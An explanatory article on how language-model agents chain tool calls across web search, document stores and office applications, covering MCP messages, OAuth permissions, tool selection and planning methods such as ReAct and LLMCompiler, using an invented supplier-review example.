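# How language models coordinate web search, internal documents and office applications

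## What does it mean for a language model to coordinate several tools?

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file, search the web or send a message on its own, but it can write a request in a format that other software recognises and carries out, and then read the result. The request is a *tool call*, and the system it goes to, such as a search engine, document store, spreadsheet or mail service, is a *tool*. A model coordinates several tools when it makes a series of calls towards one goal and chooses each call based on the results so far.

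The model, acting as the *coordinator*, chooses the tool calls. The software around it, the *harness*, assembles the model's input, executes the calls and returns the results. The model and harness together make up an *agent*.

### The loop

In an invented example, a purchasing manager types, "Check the news on Norvane Packaging, compare its contract with last year's spending, update the renewals spreadsheet, write a memo and email it to the finance director."

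The harness first puts together the model's input. This holds the manager's request, any standing instructions from her employer, and a *tool definition* for each available tool: its name, a description of what it does, and the format of the arguments it takes. The model reads all this and writes something. It may write an ordinary answer, or it may write a tool call like this one:

```json
{"tool": "read_spending",
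 "arguments": {"supplier": "Norvane Packaging", "year": 2025}}
```

The harness recognises the call, checks that the arguments fit the definition, sends the query to the finance system and adds the reply to the model's input:

```json
{"supplier": "Norvane Packaging", "year": 2025,
 "total": 262480, "currency": "EUR", "invoices": 41}
```

The model then reads everything again, including its own call and the reply, and writes again. If an earlier call retrieved a contract that caps yearly spending at €240,000, the model can report an overspend of €22,480 and may move on to the spreadsheet. The loop ends when the model writes an answer without a tool call. The harness can also end the loop sooner if the task reaches a limit on steps or money, or pause it if an action needs the manager's approval.

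The model never accesses the finance system directly. The harness holds the login and can block a call. All the model's information about the finance system also comes through the harness. If the query leaves out invoices booked under Norvane's old name without a warning, the model receives an incomplete total with no sign that anything is missing.

### Tokens and the context window

Developers measure a model's input and output in *tokens*, units of text that are often a short word or part of one. The *context window* is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at one time. The loop's instructions, tool definitions, calls and results all have to fit within this limit.

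Text length matters more for an agent than for a single question because the model works from all the accumulated text at every step. Suppose the opening input takes 5,000 tokens and each call with its result adds 2,000. A task with seven calls requires the model to read its input eight times, once before each call and once before the final answer. The input grows from 5,000 to 19,000 tokens, and the model reads 96,000 tokens in total. For an opening input of *b* tokens, *r* tokens added per call and *n* calls, the total is (*n* + 1)*b* + *n*(*n* + 1)*r*/2, so it grows with the square of the number of calls. Seventy calls would require about 5.3 million tokens, roughly 55 times as many for ten times the calls. Providers can store the computation for the repeated text, which lowers the bill, but the text still takes up space in the context window.

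Each step of a task uses tokens, so the AI company Anthropic advises users in *Get started with Claude Cowork* to start a new conversation for unrelated work so that the model does not carry extra context. Context windows have also grown. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), the company offered a one-million-token window, in beta, with its Sonnet 4.6 model in February 2026. In November 2025, its chat product had begun summarising earlier messages when a conversation neared the limit, a technique known as *compaction*.

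### Seven calls for one supplier

In its simplest form the Norvane review takes seven calls.

| Call | What it needs | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Web search for news | The supplier's name | None |
| 2. Contract look-up in the document store | The supplier's name | None |
| 3. Spending read from the finance system | The supplier's name and the year | None |
| 4. Address look-up in the staff directory | The job title "finance director" | None |
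| 5. Spreadsheet update | Contract terms and spending | A changed row |
| 6. Memo creation | News, contract terms and spending | A new file |
| 7. Email | The memo and the address | A sent message |

The first four calls only read data, and the model could make them in any order or all at once. The last three are *state changes*, calls with a lasting effect. They also depend on the results of earlier calls, so a wrong total in call 3 ends up in the spreadsheet, the memo (either directly or through the spreadsheet) and the email to the finance director. A person can restore the spreadsheet row but can't reliably take back the email.

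A chatbot with web search could make the first tool call and summarise the news. The manager would then have to coordinate the rest herself by opening the contract, looking up the spending, filling in the row and writing to her colleague. Anthropic's *Choosing between Claude Cowork or Chat* makes much the same distinction: a person steers a chat turn by turn, but delegates a goal to an agent and comes back to a finished result.

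A fixed automation script differs in another way. It can reach the same systems and change the same records, but a programmer has set the order of the steps in advance. For a review that never varies, a script is probably the better choice because it is inexpensive and does the same thing every time. But it fails if the contract is filed under the supplier's former name. A coordinator that gets an empty result can search again under the old name. If it reads in the news that Norvane has a new owner, it can look for a clause on change of ownership. This flexibility makes a coordinator harder to test, because the same request may lead to different calls on different days, and one good run is weak evidence about the next.

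### Six elements of delegated work

*Work Agents*, a survey from October 2026 (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), describes delegated digital work through six elements. The *task* (T) is the objective and its constraints, permissions and conditions for completion. The *model* (M) interprets the available information and proposes actions. The *harness* (H) supplies context, runs the tools and handles errors. The *workspace* (E) is the environment of files, applications, records and other people, whose state changes as the work goes on. The *outcome* (O) is what the agent produces, and *verification* (V) compares the evidence with what the task required.

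They write the relation in two lines, here slightly simplified, where E₀ is the workspace at the start, Eₜ the workspace at time *t*, τ the record of actions and feedback up to then, and S the resulting assessment:

(T, E₀) → (τ, Eₜ, Oₜ), carried out by M and H

S = V(T, E₀, τ, Eₜ, Oₜ)

The second line is more useful because verification covers the state of the workspace and the record of actions as well as the outcome. For Norvane, the outcome includes a memo, which may read very well even if the agent updated the spreadsheet row for Norvane Logistics, a different firm. An assessor who looked only at the memo would miss this error. Catching it requires comparing the spreadsheet before and after.

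For the same reason, Xu and colleagues separate four things that are easy to confuse: an action the agent has attempted, a call the interface has accepted, an effect that has reached the target system, and an effect that someone or something has checked against the requirement. If a mail service replies "accepted", that shows only that the interface accepted the call, and the finance director may still not have the memo.

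The survey also sorts tasks along two dimensions. *Persistence* concerns when the responsibility ends. The Norvane review ends once the email is sent, but it would continue if the renewal also needed the director's approval or if the manager wanted the row kept current until the contract lapsed. *Openness* concerns how much the agent has to find out while it works. The manager's request doesn't include the contract's file name, the director's address or a rule for which invoices count as last year's.

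By these definitions, a chatbot and a coordinator differ in degree. Xu and colleagues count even a question-answering system as a minimal work agent, provided that someone delegates the answering to it and checks the answers. Its harness only passes text back and forth, and its workspace is material it reads but never changes. The supplier review has the same six elements, but its harness is much fuller and mistakes remain in its workspace.

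### From research idea to office product

The research behind the loop dates from 2022. In May the Israeli company AI21 Labs described MRKL, a design in which a language model hands parts of a question to separate modules such as a calculator or a database. In October researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct, in which the model writes out its reasoning, takes an action, observes the result and repeats. Meta followed in February 2023 with Toolformer, a model trained to insert calls to tools such as a search engine into its own text. In June 2023 OpenAI added *function calling* to its commercial API, so that developers could supply tool definitions and get back a structured call instead of extracting one from prose.

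Each link between a model and a service still needed its own code. In November 2024 Anthropic published the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard that services use to offer tools and data to agents. OpenAI's Operator, a consumer product released in January 2025, browsed the web, filled in forms and placed orders. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* reported that Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, could also draw on a user's Gmail and GitHub accounts.

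### The products in late 2026

Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a preview on 12 January 2026. It initially ran in a virtual machine (a sealed-off simulated computer) on the user's own Mac. Anthropic made it generally available for Mac and Windows in April, and in July began moving sessions to its own servers. The model's code now runs there in an isolated environment, and a task continues after the user closes her laptop. According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, the desktop app must still be open for Cowork to use local files, local MCP servers or the user's browser, or to control her screen.

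Links to outside services are called *connectors*. The important change for work like the Norvane review came on 7 July 2026, when Anthropic added write tools to its Microsoft 365 connector. The connector could already search. With the write tools on, Claude can also send email, manage calendars, and create and update files in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's file stores. Administrators must first consent to the new permissions, and Teams, the chat and meetings service, remains read-only.

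Microsoft's own product, Copilot Cowork, draws on Anthropic's technology, as TechRadar's *Microsoft makes Copilot Cowork open to everyone* noted. Microsoft showed it in March 2026, opened it to customers in its Frontier early-access programme on 30 March, and made it generally available on 16 June. It runs in Microsoft's cloud, within the customer's existing Microsoft 365 security controls. A component named Work IQ finds relevant material in the organisation's mail, meetings, chats and documents, and plugins connect the agent to Microsoft's Dynamics 365 business software and to outside services such as monday.com and Morningstar. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) lists four components of the price: model use, context retrieval, tool calls and running time.

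At its Ignite conference on 17 November 2026, Microsoft made Office in Copilot and Home, which joins Chat and Cowork in one starting page, generally available, according to Spataro's *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (2026). A setting named Auto picks the model and the amount of effort for each task. For Frontier customers, Auto can also divide a complex job among several *subagents* that work side by side on different models, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026). Autopilot can watch Teams channels and follow up on emails without a request. Each Autopilot has its own identity in the company's directory and a named person responsible for it, as TecnoAndroid's *Copilot Workspaces e Autopilot, l'agente che lavora senza prompt* (2026) reported.

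Most customers could not yet use much of this. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 announced features and found 76 generally available, mostly for the Azure cloud platform rather than Word, Excel or Outlook. Autopilot, the shared Copilot Workspaces and Copilot Code all required early access, an extra licence or both. Microsoft says nearly 80% of the Fortune 500 use Cowork, but that figure counts companies, not employees or finished tasks.

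OpenAI's counterpart is ChatGPT Work, launched on 9 July 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes it as an agent that gathers information across a user's applications, produces documents, slides and spreadsheets, and can work on a project for hours. It runs in the cloud or on the user's computer, where it can use local files and desktop applications with permission. Its plugins connect to Slack, Gmail, Google Calendar and Notion, among others, and OpenAI's *AI for your operations team's most ambitious work* adds SharePoint and Google Drive. The short description of the Gmail plugin in OpenAI's *Plugins and skills* mentions finding emails and drafting replies but not sending them, so ChatGPT Work might only draft the Norvane memo and leave the manager to send it. A second OpenAI agent, Dots, has its own virtual computer and can monitor web pages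 for changes. OpenAI launched it in September for its most expensive individual plan and later extended it to Plus subscribers, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*.

Google introduced Gemini Enterprise, its agent platform for organisations, in October 2025. The platform runs on Google Cloud. At launch, Google listed connections to its own Workspace applications, Microsoft 365 and business systems such as Salesforce and SAP.

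In several of these products, the user no longer chooses between a chatbot and an agent. On 16 September, Anthropic began making everything in Cowork available from any conversation. Microsoft's Home now offers to move a request from Chat to Cowork when it looks too large for a plain answer. OpenAI also plans to bring Work into ordinary chat, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT could soon do much more than answer questions*, but OpenAI has not given a date for all users. The manager who asks about Norvane may get a paragraph of news or a changed spreadsheet from the same text box, depending on how she words the request and which tools she has connected.

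## How are web search, document stores and office applications connected to a model?

The harness needs a connection to every system that the Norvane review uses. Developers commonly provide one through a tool written for one service, an MCP server, code that works directly on files, or control of the screen by mouse and keyboard. The choice affects how much of an application the model sees and how much it can damage.

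### Four routes to the same spreadsheet

An *API* (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. For a purpose-built API tool, a developer writes a tool definition, such as `update_renewal_row`, and the code that turns each call into a request to the spreadsheet service. The model can change only what the developer exposed. If the tool accepts a supplier, an end date and a yearly total, the model can't use it to delete a sheet. Web search usually works this way too, with the tool sending a query and returning a list of titles, addresses and short extracts. These tools typically fail by leaving something out. For example, if the code returns the first 50 of 300 invoices and drops the note about further pages, the model will add up only those 50.

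The model uses an MCP server in much the same way. The service's operator or a third party writes the tool definitions and code once, and any harness that supports the protocol can use them. The agent's developer therefore has less control over the wording of the definitions and the format of the results.

With direct file work, the model writes a short program that opens `renewals.xlsx`, finds the row, changes it and saves the file. This suits a sheet with thousands of rows, because the model reads only what the program prints. But the program can change anything in that file or any other file it can access, and writing to the wrong column raises no error. Some spreadsheet libraries don't recalculate formulas, so a total may keep its old value until someone opens the file in Excel. If the program worked on a downloaded copy, uploading it can overwrite an edit a colleague made in the meantime.

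Screen control works even if the application has no API. The harness takes a screenshot, the model writes an action such as a click at certain coordinates, and the harness performs it and takes another screenshot. The screenshots leave out anything not displayed, such as a hidden column or a row below the edge of the window. Updating one row might take a dozen steps, and a click can land in the wrong place if a pop-up appears.

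| Route | What the model sees | What it can change | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built API tool | The definition and the returned fields | What the developer exposed | Missing data without a warning |
| MCP server | The server's definitions and results | What the server's tools and the login allow | Unclear or clashing tools, refused access |
| Code on files | What the program prints | Any file within the program's reach | Wrong cell, stale formula, overwritten edit |
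| Screen control | The visible part of the screen | Anything the logged-in user could | Misplaced click, missed content |

An agent can use several types of connection in one task. If a service has an API or an MCP server, using it is usually better than controlling the screen, because the reply can identify the changed record and the harness can check it. Screen control is useful for programs that have neither, such as an old finance program.

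### Why agents and services share a protocol

Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) describes MCP as a replacement for the separate code written for each connection. *What is Model Context Protocol?*, also from Anthropic, gives Google Drive, Slack and Figma as examples of services that each needed their own integration. If *m* agents each need to reach *n* services, developers must write *m* × *n* integrations. With a shared protocol, each agent needs one client and each service needs one server, for a total of *m* + *n*. For 5 agents and 40 services, that is 45 pieces of software instead of 200.

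The protocol saves less work than this suggests, because it fixes the format of the messages but not their meaning. One server's `find_contract` may search only signed contracts while another's includes drafts, and the model has to learn this from the tool descriptions. Logins also still take a lot of work to set up. In its announcement of the July specification, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported that implementers spend most of their integration time on authorization.

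The project's main software kits had close to half a billion monthly downloads, according to the same announcement. Automated builds can download the same kit many times, so the figure is a poor guide to the number of users. Anthropic no longer governs the protocol alone. In December 2025, it announced that it was donating MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, according to the Model Context Protocol blog.

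### An MCP exchange, step by step

The part of the harness that speaks MCP is the *client*. Suppose it connects to a server for the company's document store. It first sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool definitions:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1,
 "result": {
  "resultType": "complete",
  "tools": [{
    "name": "find_contract",
    "description": "Search signed contracts by supplier",
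    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {"supplier": {"type": "string"}},
      "required": ["supplier"]}}],
  "ttlMs": 300000,
  "cacheScope": "private"}}
```

The `inputSchema` sets the format of the arguments. The last two fields let the client reuse the list for five minutes (300,000 milliseconds) but do not allow shared systems to store it for other users. Each definition takes up space in the model's input.

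When the model asks for the contract, the client turns its request into a `tools/call` message:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "find_contract",
            "arguments": {"supplier": "Norvane Packaging"}}}
```

The server searches the store and replies under the same `id`:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2,
 "result": {
  "resultType": "complete",
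  "content": [{"type": "text",
    "text": "Norvane_2024.pdf: yearly cap EUR 240,000"}],
  "isError": false}}
```

The harness adds the text to the model's input, and the loop continues. These examples leave out the protocol version and client details that real requests also include.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the page of the specification that defines these messages, distinguishes two kinds of error. A *protocol error* means the request itself was faulty, for instance because it named an unknown tool, and a model can rarely fix it. A *tool execution error* comes back as a result with `isError` set to true and a message such as "Year must have four digits". Clients should pass execution errors to the model, which can correct the argument and try again.

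A server can also request more information. If the manager's spreadsheet has rows for both Norvane Packaging and Norvane Logistics, the server can return `input_required` with a question about which one to update. The client shows the manager the question and repeats the original call with her answer attached. This works only if the server's developer foresaw the ambiguity. A server that takes the first match may update the wrong row and still return a success message.

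Tool names need to be unique only within one server. If the document store and the mail service both offer a tool named `search`, the client should tell them apart, such as by adding a prefix to each name. A server can label a tool as read-only or destructive. Under the Model Context Protocol, clients should not trust these labels unless they trust the server, because its developer could apply the read-only label to a tool that deletes files.

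Tool results are less standardised than tool calls. A server may return the same output as text and as structured data. In August 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers acknowledged that the server's developer can't know which version a client will show the model. If the text gives only a total and the structured data lists all 41 invoices, two agents could call the same tool and work from different evidence. The maintainers plan to redesign this part of the protocol.

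### What changed in July 2026

Under the previous version, from November 2025, a client had to open with an `initialize` exchange. The server returned a session identifier, which the client attached to every later request. Large services run many copies of a server and spread requests among them, so they had to send each client back to the same copy or let all copies share a store of sessions. According to the Model Context Protocol's announcement of the release candidate in May, the new version removes both the handshake and the session. Each request carries its own protocol version and client details, so any copy can answer it. A client can first send an optional `server/discover` request to learn the server's capabilities.

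An application can still keep track of work across calls. For example, a server that opens a draft can return a handle for it, which the model passes back in the next call.

The new version also requires each web request to include the method and the tool's name in its header. A company's gateway can now allow calls to `find_contract` and block calls to `send_email` without reading the message body.

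A client that loses the connection during a reply must send the request again under a new number, according to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes. Repeating a contract look-up is harmless, but if the mail service had already sent the memo, a repeat could send it twice unless the server recognises the duplicate.

**Long-running work.** An ordinary call keeps the client waiting until the server answers. This works badly for calls such as preparing a report, the example in Vaswani's *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (2026). The *Tasks* extension, which replaces an experimental feature of the November version, lets the server return a task identifier at once. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the client then checks the status at intervals with `tasks/get`, and the server returns `working`, `input_required`, `completed`, `failed` or `cancelled`.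 If the finance system needs twenty minutes to collect Norvane's invoices under all its former names, the client can disconnect, restart and resume with the same identifier. It can also answer a question from the server before the task finishes. A request to cancel doesn't bind the server, so the work may continue after the manager presses "stop". Both sides must support the extension, and the server decides when to use it.

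**Authorization.** MCP logins use *OAuth*, a standard that lets a user grant a program limited access to an account without giving it her password. The program receives an *access token*, which proves it has that access and is unrelated to the tokens in which developers measure text. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes the steps. The server refuses the client's first request and indicates where to log in and which permissions to ask for. The client opens a browser, where the manager signs in and approves. The client then exchanges the resulting code for an access token, which it attaches to every later request. Each server must reject tokens issued for any other server, so a token for the document store doesn't give access to the mailbox.

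The July version brings this closer to how companies already use OAuth and *OpenID Connect*, a sign-in standard built on OAuth. An agent with ten connectors may use several login services, and a malicious one could get the agent to send it a code issued by a legitimate one. The client must now compare the issuer named in the response with the issuer it recorded before opening the browser. This protection is incomplete because login services should include the issuer in their responses but don't yet have to. Clients must also keep each login service's credentials separate. Authorization remains optional in MCP, and servers on the user's own computer normally take their credentials from that computer's settings.

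This was still the current version at the end of November 2026. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated on 16 November, gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version, replacing an earlier target of December 2026. Extensions can appear between versions, and the protocol's list of proposals marks an extension for events as final. Products adopt versions at their own pace. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), the company was still rolling out support on the day of the July release.

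### Whose permissions does the agent use?

The login sequence above gives the agent *delegated* permissions: it acts for the manager, within her rights. An agent can instead have an account of its own, as Microsoft's Autopilot does. For the Norvane review the two arrangements might look like this:

| | Acting for the manager | Acting from its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Those she can open | Those in folders shared with the account |
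| Spending data | Her department's | Whatever its role allows, perhaps every department's |
| Renewals spreadsheet | Editable if she can edit it and has granted write access | Editable if the owner has given the account that right |
| Email | Comes from her address | Comes from the agent's address |
| If she changes jobs | Access changes with hers | Access stays until someone removes it |

An *OAuth scope* narrows delegated access further by limiting which operations a token permits. In the specification's examples, `files:read` covers reading and `files:write` covers changes. A call should succeed only if the scope permits the operation and the manager has access to the file. With `files:read` alone, the agent can read the Norvane contract, but the server refuses the spreadsheet update and names the missing scope. The client can then ask the manager to approve that scope. A server may also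 omit tools the token doesn't permit from its list, so `update_renewal_row` would not be available to the model.

Scopes are often broad. A manager who grants `files:write` so that the agent can update one spreadsheet may give it access to every file she can edit. The agent's access also depends on whether the server checks her permissions for each file. If the server's developer connected it to the document store through a single account with broad access and checked only the scope, the agent could read files that the manager can't.

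Giving an agent its own account makes it easier to see in the logs who did what, and lets the agent work when nobody is signed in. But if the account can see every department's spending, anyone allowed to instruct the agent can ask it for figures they couldn't open themselves. The Model Context Protocol's support for such accounts is unfinished. Its August roadmap describes authorization as built around a person approving access in a browser, and lists replacing the pasted keys and long-lived tokens that agents use instead as a goal. For delegated access, companies can already use the Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension to assign servers to employees centrally, so employees don't have to approve each one.

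### Internal search and files shared too widely

Opening every file for each question would take too long, so companies build an *index* in advance. A program reads the documents, splits them into passages and stores each passage with its source and the people and groups allowed to open it. Many indexes also store a numerical representation of each passage's meaning, so a search for "supplier price rise" can find a contract clause on "annual indexation".

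When the agent searches for Norvane, the search service looks up the manager's identity and groups and removes any passage she isn't allowed to open. It has to do this before the text reaches the model, because telling the model to keep a passage secret is much weaker protection than leaving it out of the input.

The filter relies on a copy of the permissions, which can be out of date. If an administrator restricts access to a folder at nine in the morning and the index updates at midnight, searches can still return the folder's contents all day. Some systems avoid this by checking permissions with the document store at the time of the search, which makes answers slower.

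A system can apply file permissions correctly even when they were set too broadly. Suppose that two years ago someone in corporate strategy saved notes on a possible purchase of Norvane and shared the folder with the whole company, because that was quicker than listing six names. The manager has been able to open the notes ever since, but she didn't know they existed. Ordinary search could have found them if she had looked. An agent asked to review Norvane may run several searches with different wordings, open the notes and mention the possible purchase in the memo. Every permission check passes, and the manager may not notice where the information came from before the email goes out.

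Giving the agent its own account helps only if the company keeps that account out of all-staff groups. Otherwise the agent can also read the notes, no matter who is asking.

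## How does a model choose tools and put the steps in order?

In the request for the Norvane review, the manager names no tools and only hints at the order of the steps. The model has to work out that it needs `read_spending` to find "last year's spending", and that the memo must be written before it can be emailed. Developers can leave both decisions to the model or support it with a search function for tools, a written plan or several agents working together.

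### Matching a request to a tool definition

Tool definitions are ordinary text in the model's input, and the model picks a tool much as it picks any other word. It writes the call token by token, and the text it has read makes some next tokens more probable than others. If a definition reads "Returns invoice totals by supplier and year", a request for "last year's spending" makes that tool's name a likely choice. The model fills in the arguments the same way, but it needs today's date in its input to turn "last year" into `2025`.

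The harness can check that a call fits the argument format, but a well-formed call may still be the wrong one. Suppose the finance system offers `get_supplier_total` for orders placed and `get_supplier_spend` for invoices paid, and both descriptions read "Get the yearly figure for a supplier". The model has little basis for choosing between them. Either call returns a plausible sum in euros, so a wrong choice may go unnoticed.

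According to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and giving it the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. Confusing those two could post a private note to a whole channel. Anthropic's example of a bad definition is a tool named `query_db_orders` with the description "Execute order query". The better version, `search_customer_orders`, lists what the tool can search by and what it returns.

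A developer who builds a whole agent can read all its tool definitions and rewrite the ones that clash. This is harder with MCP, because users combine servers whose developers may never have seen each other's work. In the Microsoft Research talk *Tool-space Interference*, Payne uses the title term for cases where adding a reasonable tool makes the agent worse at the whole task. Payne also described a project from the summer of 2025 in which a team analyzed nearly 1,500 public MCP servers. The team found tools with overlapping names, such as `search`, `web_search` and `bing_search`, and many servers with more than 20 tools. OpenAI's API accepts at most 128 tools, and its documentation recommends staying well below 20.

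Models can choose the wrong tool even when the tools have clear names. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulates the customer-support department of an online shop that sells PC parts. When asked for the price of a PC build, Claude Opus 4.6 called `searchBuilds` and added up the component prices. It didn't try `searchProducts` to see whether the shop sold the same configuration ready-made for less. The researchers often saw models settle on the first plausible tool without checking whether another would give a better answer.

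### Tool search and example calls

Long lists of tool definitions also take up a lot of the model's input. In an example from Anthropic, the definitions of 58 tools from five MCP servers take up about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. The number of tools is a poor guide to the total because definitions vary in length. GitHub's 35 tools take about 26,000 tokens and Slack's 11 take about 21,000, so the average Slack definition is more than twice as long. The model reads its whole input at every step, so in a review with seven separate calls it would read those 55,000 tokens eight times, or about 440,000 tokens in all.

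*Tool search* leaves most tool definitions out of the input until the model needs them. At the start, the model sees a search tool of about 500 tokens and perhaps a few tools the developer keeps loaded. For the Norvane review, it might search for "supplier spending". The search tool compares the query with the names and descriptions of all available tools, and the full definitions of the best matches go into the model's input so that it can call those tools. In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, this reduces the initial input from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700.

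Anthropic reported that with tool search, accuracy on MCP evaluations that use large tool libraries rose from 49% to 74% for Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the newer Opus 4.5. These were internal tests of the company's own feature. The stronger model gained much less, perhaps because it was already better at finding the right tool in a long list.

The search can also miss the right tool. If the finance tool's description is "Query ledger by vendor", a search that matches words won't find it under "supplier spending", and the model may proceed as if it had no access to the figures. With the full list in its input, the model could have matched "supplier" to "vendor". Anthropic recommends tool search when definitions take more than 10,000 tokens or there are at least ten tools, and sees less benefit if every session uses all of them.

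Even with the right tool, the model can get the arguments wrong. An argument format can require a text field for the contract's end date but may not specify whether "03/04/2027" means 3 April or 4 March. Anthropic's *tool use examples* add a few sample calls to the definition, which show the date format, the form of an ID, and which optional fields belong together. In Anthropic's internal tests, examples raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90%. But they also make each definition longer and may not help every model. As Payne noted, OpenAI recommends examples of tool calls for its chat models but discourages them for its reasoning models, and the developer of an MCP server generally can't know which model will read the definitions.

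### The review as a dependency graph

A *dependency graph* shows which calls have to wait for others. Each call is a point, and an arrow runs from one call to another that needs its result. The seven calls in the Norvane review fall into three layers.

| Layer | Call | Needs results from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | News search | None |
| 1 | Contract look-up | None |
| 1 | Spending read | None |
| 1 | Address look-up | None |
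| 2 | Spreadsheet update | Contract, spending |
| 2 | Memo creation | News, contract, spending |
| 3 | Email | Memo, address |

Calls in the same layer can run at the same time. If each call takes 5 seconds, seven calls in sequence take 35 seconds, and three parallel layers take 15. For calls of different lengths, the earliest time at which call *v* can finish is

*f*(*v*) = *d*(*v*) + max *f*(*u*),

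where *d*(*v*) is the call's own duration and the maximum covers every call *u* whose result *v* needs (it is zero if there are none). The shortest possible time for the task is the length of the longest chain in the graph. If the finance system takes 20 seconds, the chain from spending to memo to email takes 30 seconds, and a faster news search won't help.

Parallel calls also save tokens, because the model reads its input once per layer instead of once per call. If the input starts at 5,000 tokens and each call adds 2,000, as assumed earlier, the model reads 5,000, 13,000, 17,000 and 19,000 tokens, for a total of 54,000. It would read 96,000 if it made one call at a time.

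The hard part is drawing the correct arrows between steps. If the memo quotes a total that a formula in the spreadsheet calculates, the model has to update the spreadsheet before writing the memo, and the review takes four layers and 20 seconds. The table also has no arrow from the spreadsheet to the email, so the finance director could receive a memo that describes the renewals spreadsheet as up to date even though the update failed.

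Some calls don't need an earlier result but would benefit from one. In one CoreCraft task, a customer had a problem with a monitor. GPT-5.2 immediately searched the help articles for general monitor advice and missed the right article. Mehta and colleagues point out that it should first have looked up the order to learn which monitor the customer owned. The Norvane contract might likewise mention the supplier's former name, which would improve the news search and the spending query. A coordinator that runs all four look-ups at once saves 15 seconds but has to repeat two of them if the name matters.

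### Deciding after each result

In the simplest approach, the model makes one call, reads the result and decides on the next call. *ReAct* (2022) follows this pattern and adds written reasoning between the calls. It extends the set of actions *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language, so a sentence such as "The contract search came back empty, so I should try the former name" also counts as an action. This sentence changes nothing outside the model, but it becomes part of the input for the next step.

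With ReAct, the model can base each decision on everything it has learned so far, so it can still look up the contract's change-of-ownership clause after finding news of a new owner. This takes more time and tokens because calls run one at a time and the model must reread the input for each one.

Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, also found that a ReAct agent sometimes repeated a call it had already made, or stopped early and answered from incomplete results. On questions that combined look-ups with arithmetic, the open model LLaMA-2 70B repeated calls in about 20% of cases. Instructions to avoid both errors improved accuracy but didn't eliminate them.

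### Planning first

A plan-first agent writes down all the steps before it makes any call. ReWOO, a design from 2023, separates the planning from the calls and their results to save tokens. The plan needs *placeholders* for results that don't exist yet. For the Norvane review it might look like this:

```
$1 = web_search("Norvane Packaging news")
$2 = find_contract("Norvane Packaging")
$3 = read_spending("Norvane Packaging", 2025)
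$4 = find_address("finance director")
$5 = update_renewal_row("Norvane Packaging", $2, $3)
$6 = write_memo($1, $2, $3)
$7 = send_email($4, $6)
```

A person can read this plan before anything happens, and a program can carry it out without going back to the planner after each step, although `write_memo` would have to call a language model to write the memo. But the planner wrote steps 5 to 7 before it had any results. If the contract search returns nothing because the file is under Norvane's old name, a simple executor passes the empty result to step 5 and continues. The spreadsheet row and the finance director's memo will then both lack the contract terms.

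*LLMCompiler*, the system Kim, Moon and colleagues built, runs such a plan in parallel. A planner model writes the steps, using placeholders that show which steps depend on which. As soon as a step's inputs are ready, a second component, which needs no language model, replaces the placeholders with actual results and sends the step to a third component to run. The email step would start when the memo and address were ready, even if the spreadsheet update was still running.

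The team compared this method with ReAct, giving both the same tools. One test used 113 questions such as whether a merged Stanford and UCLA would have more Nobel laureates than UC Berkeley, which takes three searches, an addition and a comparison. With GPT-4 Turbo, the average time fell from 35.9 to 16.7 seconds and the input from 46,000 to 9,200 tokens, while accuracy hardly changed, going from 89.1% to 89.4%. With LLaMA-2 70B, accuracy rose from 59.6% to 68.1%, largely because the fixed plan kept the model from repeating calls or stopping too early. The savings in time and tokens come from the structure of the task, so they should still apply to current models. The gain in accuracy may not, because it came from fixing the errors of a 2023 model.

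Parallel calls can also make an agent more thorough. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent has to find the item that best fits a description. With GPT-4, ReAct succeeded in 35.2% of 500 tasks and LLMCompiler in 55.6%. According to Kim, Moon and colleagues, ReAct often chose an item before gathering enough information about the alternatives, while LLMCompiler opened all the items that a search returned, typically ten. LLMCompiler took 26.7 seconds per task, compared with 19.9 for ReAct.

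When a result overturns a plan, LLMCompiler can *replan* by sending the results back to the planner, which writes a new set of steps. A plan can include a simple branch, such as "if the contract search is empty, try the old name". Replanning is for results that the plan doesn't cover. Replanning was tested on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24 and each round depends on the partial results of the last. With GPT-4, LLMCompiler solved 75.3% of the games in 84 seconds on average, compared with 74% in 241 seconds for a method that explored the options one after another.

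In the Norvane review, the best time to replan is after the first layer, when the agent has read everything but hasn't yet changed anything. By rereading the results once at that point, the agent could notice the new owner and the contract search that returned nothing before either affects the spreadsheet or the email.

Many agents combine these approaches. In November 2023 OpenAI added parallel function calling to its API, so that a model could write several independent calls in one turn. The model then reads all the results and decides on the next group. For Norvane this takes three rounds of calls, as in the graph, and the model sees the results of each layer before it starts the next. LLMCompiler used fewer tokens in the 2023 tests because it planned all the layers at once. For office work with lasting effects, the extra reading seems worth its price. (With programmatic tool calling,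 the model writes the order of the calls as an ordinary program.)

### Delegating to subagents

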